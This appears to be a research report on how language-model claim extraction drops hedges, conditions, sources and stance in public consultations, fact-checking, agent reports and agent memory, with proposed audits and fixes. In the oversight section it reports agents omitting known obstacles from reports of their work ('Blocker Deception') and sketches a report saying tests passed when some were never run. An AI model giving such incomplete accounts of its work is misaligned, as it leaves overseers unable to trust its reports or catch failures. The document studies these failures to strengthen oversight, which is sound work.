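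These scores all measure agreement on themes, not whether the output keeps an individual comment's side, strength or conditions. Suppose someone writes, "I'd support the reform, but only if assessments become fairer." Consult assigns the theme "supports the reform", and a reviewer adds "assessments should be fairer". Consult's F1 score is then 0.67. If Consult had found both themes, it would have scored a perfect 1, but the output would still lack the "only if", and the dashboard would still count the person as a supporter.

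Reviewers in the disability consultation added almost three times as many themes as they removed (19,047 against 6,498), so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. The Incubator found that these corrections hardly affected the ranking of themes, which moved by half a place on average. But the ranking covers only themes found in at least 5% of the answers to a question. If a question had 50,000 answers, a view shared by 2,499 people could be left out.

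In other tools, the risk arises at different stages. On Polis, participants vote on short statements, and the software groups people by how they voted. Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's Jigsaw unit, sorts statements into topics and summarizes both the statements and the votes, according to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*. A Jigsaw guide reports that organizers in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used the two together to plan for the county's next 25 years. A language model could still misdescribe the results, but a bad summary can't change the level of support, because that comes from votes on the statements' actual wording.

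The Habermas Machine instead aims to write statements that a group with differing views might accept. These statements are meant to depart from what each person first wrote, so approval shows that people find the compromise acceptable but doesn't show that the system understood them.

### Compared with human analysts

Without a language model, an expert would rarely read every comment with care. Human analysts sometimes code only a sample of the responses to large consultations, as the Department for Transport acknowledges. Its guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If 1% of respondents make a point, a random sample of 200 will miss it 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13). In a consultation with 50,000 responses, that 1% would be 500 people. The transport tool processes every response and lists rare themes separately.

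People also disagree about what a comment means. On questions that several people had coded, the transport tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Human analysts could also drop conditions and hedges, and the published scores don't show whether they drop fewer than a model does.

DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* estimates that analysing 500 consultations a year takes 75,000 days and costs £20 million in staff time. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days*, reports that for a review of the water industry in England and Wales, the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. If that was all the checking time, they had less than two seconds per response, so they can't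 have compared each one with its themes.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, while open comment periods attract huge numbers of people whose contributions officials struggle to use. They argue that software that can summarize thousands of comments would let more people take part in something more useful than a petition, but accept that keeping minority views in the summary is a hard technical problem.

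These are good reasons to use the tools, but reading every comment doesn't remove a bias toward one side. A random sample of 1,000 comments, coded without bias, estimates support to within about three percentage points. In the gun control example, software that read every comment was wrong by eleven percentage points. The model could search all the comments for rare points while people code a sample to estimate support.

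The Department for Transport avoids some of the problem by treating the numbers as rough. A consultation can't measure public opinion because people choose whether to respond, and in its guidance the department prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. It considers the responses valuable mostly for their depth and context. That makes it more serious when extraction drops a condition from a claim, since the condition is often the most useful part of a comment for someone drafting a policy. Officials still read some responses in full when choosing quotations for the report.

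### Letting participants approve their claims

One safeguard is to show people the claims extracted from their comments and ask whether the claims are accurate. Commenters know which side they meant to take and how strongly, which other readers have to infer, and can notice omissions that an entailment check would miss. This safeguard fits the principle of Enríquez and colleagues that AI should support people's choices, not make them. Neither the Consult evaluation nor the study by Zhu and colleagues tested it, because the people checking the output hadn't written the comments.

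An author's approval of an extracted claim is weaker evidence of their stance than it looks, because people accept wording they wouldn't have chosen. Tsirtsis and colleagues begin with an imagined user who mildly favours AI in education, gets back a much more enthusiastic post from a language model and publishes it because it is more engaging. They cite experiments in which writing assistants shifted the opinions people expressed without those people noticing. The heavy chatbot users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment were satisfied with essays that sounded less like them. A respondent who sees "Large cities should try congestion charging" might approve it and forget that they had attached a condition to their support.

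It would therefore be better to ask on the screen whether someone who read only this list would know what the author wants, how strongly and on what conditions. Asking whether each claim is accurate would repeat the weakness of checking claims one at a time.

Many people won't reply. If 30% of authors in the gun control example checked their claims and corrected every error, reported support would fall from 56% to 53%, which is still a false majority. About 55% of authors would have to check before reported support fell below half, even if supporters and opponents were equally likely to do so. If the organizers instead discarded claims that authors hadn't approved, they would favour people with time to spare, who already have an advantage in most consultations.

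Asking authors to approve extracted claims also doesn't catch errors introduced later. An author can approve "Introduce the charge, but only if the revenue goes to transport", and the software can then group it with 600 other claims under "Support for the charge", which omits the condition. To catch this, authors would need to see the group their claim was placed in and the sentence in the report that describes that group. Polis avoids much of this problem because people vote on the exact wording that organizers will count, but someone voting on another person's statement can't add a condition that it leaves out.

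## Effects on the oversight of AI systems

People who oversee AI systems often see only short claims that a model has extracted from a text. They have far more text to check than an official who doubts a summary of a consultation and can read some of the comments. They use these claims to check the facts in long answers, follow the work of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools) through condensed reports, and inspect the notes that agents save for later. These texts contain hedges, caveats and second-hand claims, even though they aren't essays, and losing one can change what the overseer does.

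### Marking a careful answer wrong

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues explain in *FACTREASONER* (2025) that most systems that check long answers still work like FActScore. The last step compares each claim with retrieved passages, not with the sentence the claim came from. The answer's score, called precision, is the share of claims that the passages support.

Suppose a model writes that a food additive "may cause" headaches. Studies disagree, so the sentence is accurate. The extractor records that the additive "causes" headaches. The checker correctly finds that the evidence doesn't establish this claim, but the model never made it.

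Suppose an answer makes ten accurate claims, three of them hedged. If the extractor strips those three hedges and the checker rejects the resulting claims, precision falls from 100% to 70%. A model that left out the three uncertain points would score 100%, and a model that stated them without hedges would also score 70%. A developer who chose or trained models by this score would favour answers that skip uncertain points, and would have no reason to prefer a hedge to a flat assertion.

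This problem remains even with a better checker. Marinescu and colleagues' FactReasoner estimates the probability that each claim is true. In one of their examples, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, and the system puts the claim's probability at 32% and counts it as unsupported. A third passage, which contradicts the second, raises the probability to 59%, and the claim then counts as supported. The word "may" would be fair in either case. If the claim omits it, the model's score depends on which passages the search happened to return.

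Nobody appears to have published a count of wrong verdicts caused by lost hedges. Some extractors would avoid the error by discarding the sentence as speculation, but then nobody checks it. Developers' documents don't always help. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a technical document about the model, gave "barely any details" of the company's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether lost hedges affect the score, or whether the benchmark extracts claims at all.

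### Marking a wrong answer right

Omission can also make a model's answer look more accurate than it is. Suppose an answer says that a drug is safe for adults, including those with kidney disease, and the part about kidney disease is false. The extractor returns "The drug is safe for adults", the checker finds support for it, and the overseer sees no error. An extractor instructed to skip recommendations could also discard "You can stop taking the tablets once you feel better", which may be the most dangerous sentence in the answer.

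Some evaluations add a recall score so that a model can't do well by saying very little. It depends on K, the number of supported claims that earns full marks:

recall = min(supported claims ÷ K, 1)

F1@K then combines precision and recall by the same formula as Semantic-F1.

If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, and K is 10, precision and recall are both 0.9, so F1@K is 0.9. If the extractor drops the false claim, precision rises to 1 and F1@K rises to about 0.95. Recall stays at 0.9 because only supported claims count toward it.

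Softening hides errors too. If the model writes "X causes Y" and the extractor records "X may cause Y", the checker can accept the claim and miss the model's overconfidence. An entailment check against the original answer would also accept the softened claim.

### Reports that leave out the obstacle

An agent may work for hours and then describe the result in a few paragraphs, which another model may shorten again. Information can be lost at either stage. Suppose an agent must test payment software but can't run the refund tests because a file is missing.

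| Where the loss occurs | The agent's report | What the overseer reads |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The payment tests passed. | The payment tests passed. |
| Extraction | The payment tests passed, but I couldn't run the refund tests because a file was missing. | The payment tests passed. |

In both cases, the overseer reads the same sentence, which passes an entailment check, and might approve the release. Rereading the agent's report would reveal the problem only in the second case. In the first, the extraction is faithful to the report, so the overseer would need a record of what the agent did.

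Current evidence mostly concerns agents' reports on their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The word "known" distinguishes these omissions from failures to notice an obstacle. The system card also has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests that OpenAI regards such omissions as more than poor summarizing.

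This finding concerns agents describing their own work, so it doesn't give an error rate for extractors or show that the same models would omit an obstacle when extracting claims from another report. An agent may have learned that reports of success earn better ratings, whereas an extractor isn't reporting on its own failures. The two kinds of loss still compound. If agents mention 90% of obstacles and the extractor keeps 80% of those, the overseer learns of only 72%.

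Hedges in these reports can matter as much as obstacles. A manager who reads "The bug is probably fixed, but I couldn't reproduce it" has reason to keep testing, but would close the case if the report said only "The bug is fixed."

### Hearsay in an agent's memory

Agents that work over many sessions can't reread every conversation, so memory products such as mem0 and LangMem have a model extract facts from each one and store them for later steps. This is claim extraction, but the reader is often another model, and a person may see the stored facts only when auditing the system.

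Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how the wording of a memory changes a decision. Five models each played an agent that grants or refuses access to a computer system. Each agent's memory contained a false claim that Alice was an administrator, when she had only viewing rights.

| Wording of the memory | Requests wrongly granted, range across models |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% |
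| The same claim, with "a user states" | 47% to 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% to 40% |
| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0% to 40% |

The 81% figure depends only on the mix of requests, because with the flat wording every model granted everything an administrator would have been allowed. Adding "probably" cut wrong decisions by at least half. Naming a source did much less, and most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion. The extractor tests described earlier give more weight to attribution than to hedges, but hedges matter more when the reader is a model like these.

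Kwon put those sentences directly into the prompt, but also tested the two memory products on longer conversations. In some of these, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory never received. Both products kept a confident statement that she had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. The lost hedge is only part of the cause, since a word-for-word memory would also have been out of date. Still, it would have shown an auditor that the fact began as a passing remark.

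### What the 55% figure means

A later study, *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), uses the term "factwashing" for this kind of loss, in which a rewrite keeps a claim but removes who said it, how sure they were or when it held. The study's best-known result, a comparison of memories from two sources, is easy to misquote.

Kwon took the business emails from the public Enron archive, choosing threads that contained quoted or forwarded messages. A model extracted 1,415 memories from these threads, and Kwon's software, which looks for lost hedges and similar changes, flagged 406 of them. Kwon then labelled a sample of flagged and unflagged memories by whether each would mislead a later reader, without knowing which had been flagged. The other source was a set of conversations Kwon wrote to contain hearsay.

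| Source | Misleading memories | Of these, lost a hedge, attribution, negation or scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed hearsay | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Business email | 29 | 2 | 7% |

The percentages are shares of the misleading memories, not of all memories. Most of the misleading email memories were simply wrong. For example, someone emailed Lynn and Steve to ask whether the logistics team could build a report, and the memory recorded that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. Only 2 of the 94 email memories with usable labels had lost their hedge, source or limits. After adjusting for how Kwon chose the sample, this implies roughly 1% to 3% of all the email memories, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

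In *Explicit, Not Longer*, a follow-up on how to store such information, Kwon (2026) restates the result as a finding that 55% of memories drawn from hearsay lose the claim's standing. This version omits the word "bad", so it covers a much larger group of memories. Extractors produce the same kind of scope shift.

Kwon's being the only author matters because Kwon defined the failure, wrote the hearsay conversations, built the detector and labelled the results. On a second blind pass over 40 of the email memories, Kwon gave the same label 70% of the time (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47), so the labels are noisy. The difference between the two sources is more reliable than either percentage. Even if 4 of the 11 hearsay cases were mislabelled, the difference (7 out of 20 against 2 out of 29) would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02).

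No such calculation can correct for the differences in how Kwon built the two sets. Kwon labelled the hearsay set earlier and in full, and describes 55% as an upper bound for that setting because ordinary conversation contains less hearsay. The study supports the conclusion that lost standing is a larger part of the problem where people pass on rumours, but it doesn't support an estimate of how often standing is lost in everyday use. Having a second person label the same memories would be an easy improvement.

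The failure occurs in a real product, mem0. Kwon gave it the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". It stored that Alice was promoted around late July or early August 2026 and now has admin access, which omits that this was a rumour and invents a date. From ten hearsay remarks, mem0 stored eight memories, and the detector flagged five. The detector also wrongly flagged one of five memories from confident sources, so five out of eight isn't a measured error rate.

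### Checking one model with another

One safeguard is to give a second model the source and the extracted claim and ask whether anything went wrong. Kwon tried this on 44 real memories, 20 of which were misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 of the 20, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. To explain why they passed the others, the models wrote that the memory captured the "core fact" or preserved the key information. Condensing a conversation also means keeping its key information, so the checker can approve a missing hedge for the same reason that the extractor removed it.

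This affects how much protection a checker gives:

undetected errors = share of claims with an error × share of those errors that the checker misses

If an extractor drops hedges from 20% of claims and the checker misses one error in ten, 2% of claims have an undetected error. But that miss rate may come from a test in which hedges were deleted at random. If the extractor mostly drops hedges that the checker also considers unimportant, the checker might miss 70% of the errors, leaving 14% of claims with an undetected error. Miss rates can differ this much between two sets of errors. In Kwon's results, Haiku caught 92% of the errors in a set of deliberately unusual phrasings, but only 30% of those in the real memories. The sets are small and differ in other ways, so the gap is a reason for caution but doesn't measure how often a checker misses errors because it shares the extractor's judgment.

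The models could detect hedges. When Kwon showed Haiku one sentence at a time and asked whether it hedged, Haiku found 79% of the hedges that expert annotators had marked. The judge that Belem and colleagues used also did well on deliberate changes when they asked it specifically about certainty. Kwon asked the checkers a broader question, whether the memory would mislead someone, and they seem to have answered it by looking for the main point. A narrower question might have worked better.

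Using a checker from another company may help, but it may still miss the extractor's errors. The five models that inflated certainty in Belem and colleagues' test on abstracts came from five different developers, but models that share a habit when rewriting don't necessarily miss the same errors when checking. No experiment appears to have paired extractors and checkers from different developers and counted the errors both miss.

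Agreement between models can't establish that their verdicts are correct, because two models that overlook the same hedges will also agree. For *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon had one Claude model rescore 1,941 memories, and 98% of its verdicts matched the original ones, which also came from Claude models. Kwon points out that this agreement can't reveal a bias the whole family shares.

A checker also needs access to the text that the extractor received. FactReasoner used one model for every stage of its experiments, but if the extractor changes "X may cause Y" to "X causes Y", using a different model for the last stage wouldn't recover the original claim, because that stage receives only the altered one. Similarly, a model that compares extracted claims with an agent's report can't detect an obstacle that the agent never mentioned.

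In one version of the access experiment in *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon let the agent look up Alice's clearance in a staff directory. None of the three models tested then granted access wrongly, and they still approved her legitimate requests. The directory was accurate by design, which a real one might not be. But it contained information that was missing from the memory, so a second model reading the same memory would not have had it.

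## How to reduce the shift and check for it

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* added three instructions to its prompts for rewriting scientific findings, telling models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the share of rewrites that changed the source's certainty, averaged across models, fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

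The first two instructions reduced errors in both directions, so models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. The instruction about certainty mostly removed this imbalance. Among paraphrases, the share that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, and the share that became less certain fell from 23.9% to 20.7%. Balanced errors distort a count of opinions less, but they still misrepresent individual authors.

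The paraphrasing test may understate the instruction's effect because the model was still told not to copy the source's phrases. The news prompt had no such rule, and distortion fell about twice as far there. An extraction prompt can go further and tell the model to copy the source's phrases.

A vaguer instruction backfired. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion.

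| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Nobody has tested this. Another possible explanation is that the prompt doesn't mention scope. "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" may be medically accurate but broader than the abstract, so avoiding false statements doesn't require restoring the abstract's limits. This would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the results worse.

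Asking the model to preserve specific features, such as hedges, conditions and who holds each claim, seems safer than asking for accuracy in general. The evidence comes from two studies with different tasks and measures, and neither used essays.

### Asking the model to check its answer

In *Stance Drift*, Liu and colleagues tried several remedies for the stance changes. Most barely changed GPT-4o-mini's preservation rate, which started at 0.570. The rate was 0.573 when the model was given worked examples and 0.569 when its answers were averaged over five shuffled orders of the options. Reflection, which means telling the model to compare its answer with the text and revise it if they don't match, raised the rate to 0.586.

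Reflection helped GPT-5.4 slightly more. The researchers then asked the model to reflect as an impartial third party, and finally raised its reasoning effort to medium so that it reasoned longer before answering. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it, and the cells show how often the model preserved each stance.

| GPT-5.4 setting | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Average |
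|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 99.6% | 14.7% | 70.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% | 59.3% |
| Reflection | 99.1% | 23.5% | 69.9% | 15.6% | 98.5% | 61.3% |
| Third-person reflection | 97.8% | 29.8% | 72.1% | 24.4% | 94.6% | 63.7% |
| Medium reasoning effort | 96.1% | 72.2% | 60.7% | 66.6% | 91.8% | 77.5% |

The last step preserved most of the mild opinions, but it also raised the share of neutral texts that were assigned a side, to about four in ten. Reflection without the extra reasoning increased the share of mild agreement extracted as disagreement from 7.6% to 25.2%. Reversing an author's stance this way is a worse error than exaggerating their enthusiasm. Medium reasoning effort cut that share to 1.0%.

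The overall benefit depends on how many mild opinions a collection contains. Annotators labelled most opinions in Persing and Ng's student essays as strong. If the same results held for that mix of stances, excluding propositions that an essay never addressed, the preservation rate would rise only from 86% to 90%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to an extractor, because Liu and colleagues changed the prompts for both writing and reading the argument, and an extractor only reads. They didn't test higher reasoning effort without reflection. Still, more reasoning is easy to try, and it produced by far the largest improvement in the experiment.

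### The conflict over temperature

Two of the studies disagree about whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, summaries written at temperature 0 were "76% less likely" to contain a generalized conclusion than those written at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was 9% to 20% higher at temperature 0 than at 1, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes were toward greater certainty.

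The 76% is a reduction in odds, which sounds larger than the change in probability. If half of the summaries at a temperature of 0.7 had a generalized conclusion, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.24 and the share from 50% to 19%, which is still a large effect. The estimate comes from 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries, and the researchers could set the temperature only for models they accessed through an API.

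The way temperature works suggests how both results could be right. If a model gives each possible next word a probability p, temperature T changes it to:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all the words)

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its likeliest wording more often, whether or not that wording is faithful. Suppose the model gives "cuts" a probability of 60% and "may cut" 40%, and treat each as a single word. At temperature 1, it drops the hedge 60% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at 0, where it always takes the likeliest option, it does so every time. If the probabilities were reversed, temperature 0 would preserve every hedge.

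The most likely wording may have been narrow in one experiment and overconfident in the other. Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope, tense and recommendations in summaries, where the most likely wording could be close to the abstract's past-tense sentences. Belem and colleagues measured certainty in single sentences, and their paraphrasing prompt discouraged such copying. The two teams also used different models and chose different higher temperatures for comparison. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to run the same models on the same texts at several temperatures and score both scope and certainty.

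Temperature seems to matter very little for labelling stance. When Liu and colleagues recalculated GPT-4o-mini's results as if the reading step had run at temperature 0, the preservation rate rose from 0.570 to 0.571. Some newer models don't let users choose the temperature, and Kwon found that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects the setting. A low temperature is still useful for making an extraction more repeatable, but the model can repeat the same mistake.

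### Giving certainty and source their own fields

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested changing the format instead of the instruction. The idea came from a small pilot in which a model restored the hedges and sources missing from an agent's notes, usually in brackets. The next compression removed them again, and the repair changed the final result in none of ten sessions. A few notes happened to put the information on a labelled line, where it seemed to survive more often.

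To test this, Kwon wrote 60 claims about subjects including medicine, news and office projects, and put each into two notes with the same content. One note gave the claim's source and certainty in labelled fields, and the other gave them in brackets after the claim. For a claim about a patient's penicillin allergy, the labelled note had a SOURCE line that listed the patient's adult son and a CERTAINTY line that marked his report as unconfirmed.

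A model then compressed the note and seven unrelated ones into at most 25 words, or at most 12. The other notes and their order were the same for both versions of the note. In a separate call, the model received only the compressed text and judged whether it presented the claim as established fact, qualified it, or left it out.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification survived, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
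| Qualification survived, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |

The remaining claims tied, often because the model had dropped both versions. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running them on Haiku. The difference was 15.6 points, and fields did better on 38 claims and brackets on 1. The replication matters because an earlier version with ten claims, all about office work, had found a difference of 3.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

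At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as bare fact but only 11% of the labelled ones. It dropped the two kinds at fairly similar rates (52% and 45%), so most of the benefit of labelling at this limit came from Haiku keeping the qualification on claims it would have stored anyway.

Kwon also varied the format to find out why it worked. Adding labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points, but padding the bracketed note with an irrelevant sentence helped neither. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences ("This came from Y. It is Z.") did about as well as the fields, although the experiment was too small to show that the two are equivalent. The benefit seems to come from stating the qualification plainly, and labels are one way to do that.

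The results are promising for extraction systems that merge or summarize claims after extracting them, because those steps resemble Kwon's compression. But they don't show that labelled fields make the first extraction more faithful. Kwon filled in every field by hand, whereas an extractor would have to determine whether "perhaps it is time to ban cloning" expresses doubt or politeness. The length limits were also tight, and Kwon doesn't claim a benefit at looser ones. Both models came from one company and judged their own output, and the only human check was Kwon's labelling of 50 memories.

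Conflicting sources are a particular concern for essays because persuasive writing often contains them. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst had conflicting sources, such as a sales team that named one office and an account plan that named another. A single source field forces both into one compressed phrase. Kwon suggests allowing more than one attribution but hasn't tested it.

### An extraction procedure for essays

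The procedure below combines these findings with the failures described in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Read the whole text and write down the thesis, including its conditions.
2. Copy each claim in the author's words, and change only what a reader needs in order to understand it alone, such as an unclear "it".
3. Record who holds the claim, how certain they are, and any conditions or limits.
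4. Record the claim's role, such as thesis, reason, objection or concession.
5. Link the claim to its passage, and show the thesis wherever the claim appears.

For the congestion-charging paragraph, this produces four records:

| Claim | Holder | Certainty | Conditions and limits | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charging probably cuts city traffic, at least where buses are good. | Author | "probably" | "at least where buses are good" | Reason | 1 |
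| Critics say congestion charging hurts the poor. | Critics | No hedge | None | Objection | 2 |
| In some cities, congestion charging may hurt the poor. | Author | "may" | "in some cities" | Concession | 2 |
| On balance, large cities should try congestion charging, provided the revenue goes to transport. | Author | "on balance" | "provided the revenue goes to transport" | Thesis | 3 |

The qualifiers appear in both the claim text and the fields because a dashboard that displayed only the first column would otherwise show the stripped claims that failed the entailment check earlier. Critics and the author also get separate records, so no field combines their opinions.

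Vasileiou and Derendiaeva (2026), in *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation*, describe a similar system for policy documents, which uses GPT-5.4 to extract arguments from disaster plans. It stores each argument's location in the text, adds a topic argument stating the document's objective, and links the other arguments to that topic argument. They tested the system on 100 extracts from four countries and compared its output with human annotations. It extracted arguments with an F1 score of 0.91. Even when given the human-annotated arguments, it scored only 0.73 for identifying which ones were related, and 0.66 when it also had to identify whether the relation was support or attack.

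Those links came from fixed rules written for disaster policy. When Vasileiou and Derendiaeva had the language model find the links itself, it scored at least 30 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their categories are unusual, and the model was given only short definitions of them, so it might do better at a simpler choice between "reason" and "concession". Even so, the role field is probably the one that most needs a human check. It also prevents a concession from looking like the author's main point.

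Software can check some of the other fields without a language model. It can confirm that the linked passage exists. Kwon provides rules that reject a record if the source text contains a hedge but the certainty field is set to "asserted", or if the text names a speaker but the source field is empty. These rules cover only the hedges on their list, and they don't check whether a filled-in source is correct.

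### An audit with blind readers

An audit should test what the claims convey to someone who hasn't read the essay. For each essay, one group reads the full text and a separate group reads only the extracted claims. Both groups answer the same questions about which side the author is on, how strongly, how confidently, and on what conditions. The auditors then compare the answers. Readers shouldn't know which extractor produced a list of claims or what result anyone expects.

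Some disagreement would occur even with perfect extraction, because people interpret essays differently. At least two people should therefore read each original, so that the audit can estimate the additional disagreement:

additional disagreement = disagreement between essay readers and claim readers − disagreement between two essay readers

Persing and Ng's annotators disagreed on 15.5% of the essay and proposition pairs they both labelled. If essay readers and claim readers disagreed on 25%, the extraction would account for roughly 9.5 percentage points of that disagreement. This estimate is approximate because a short list of claims could be easier or harder to judge than an essay even if the extraction is faithful. Where possible, the essay writers should also state their own positions before anyone extracts the claims.

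In the human test in *Stance Drift*, which gives an idea of the work involved, each person took about four hours to label 100 arguments of up to 100 words. Liu and colleagues supervised the readers and avoided crowdsourcing websites, where people might have used AI to answer. An audit of AI extraction would not be useful if its readers relied on AI.

Stance questions can miss small changes in certainty, so a second check should compare individual claims with their passages. Readers should see each pair side by side, in random order, and say which text sounds more certain. Scoring the texts separately works less well, at least for models. When Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-nano for separate scores, it often gave the same number to two sentences deliberately written to differ. Several people should judge each pair because readers disagree considerably about certainty. The audit should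 also record the direction of every error, because errors in the same direction can reverse a count.

A language model can help choose which claims people should read. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, replaced one broad question about faithfulness with many specific ones, and trained a small network to combine the scores. On answers in four languages, this raised average balanced accuracy from 76.7% to 81.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts.

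Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims contain an error, and a judge is right 82% of the time on both the good claims and the bad ones. It would flag 164 of the bad claims, miss the other 36, and wrongly flag 144 good ones. People could concentrate on the 308 flagged claims, but they would also need to read a random sample of the rest. The judge might do much worse on lost hedges, since the two checkers that Kwon tested on real memories missed at least half of the errors.

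The software that reads a judge's replies can also introduce errors. An early version of Kwon's program discarded badly formatted replies, which were the ones that listed two surviving qualifications. On the affected data, the bug inflated the apparent benefit of labelled fields from 4.0 points to 9.3. Auditors should save every raw reply and report how many the program couldn't read.

### How many claims to check

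For a simple random sample of independent claims, the number needed to estimate an error rate p within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If about 20% of claims have an error, an audit accurate to within 5 percentage points requires a sample of about 246 claims (n = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.0025).

Claims from the same essay aren't independent, because an extractor that misunderstands an author's irony may get several claims wrong at once. With m claims per essay and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same essay, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

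1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 claims per essay and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the audit needs about 713 claims from 36 essays. The correlation is an assumption, and a pilot should estimate it. At 0.3, the audit would need about 1,650 claims from 83 essays.

Checking fewer claims per essay is more efficient if reading the essays takes little effort. With five randomly chosen claims from each essay and a correlation of 0.1, about 345 claims from 69 essays would be enough.

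These numbers apply to errors in individual claims. When measuring the share of essays whose overall stance shifted, each essay counts once, however many claims it contains. With 36 essays and a 20% error rate, the margin of error would be 13 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 246 essays. Mild opinions need a larger share of the sample than random selection would give them, since they made up only 15% of Persing and Ng's pairs. A random sample of 246 would include about 37 of them, too few for a precise estimate on the opinions that models have most trouble preserving.

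Reversals of the author's side may be rare, but they are serious enough to need a stricter limit. Finding none in 300 randomly chosen essays rules out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, while finding none in 36 rules out only rates above about 8%.
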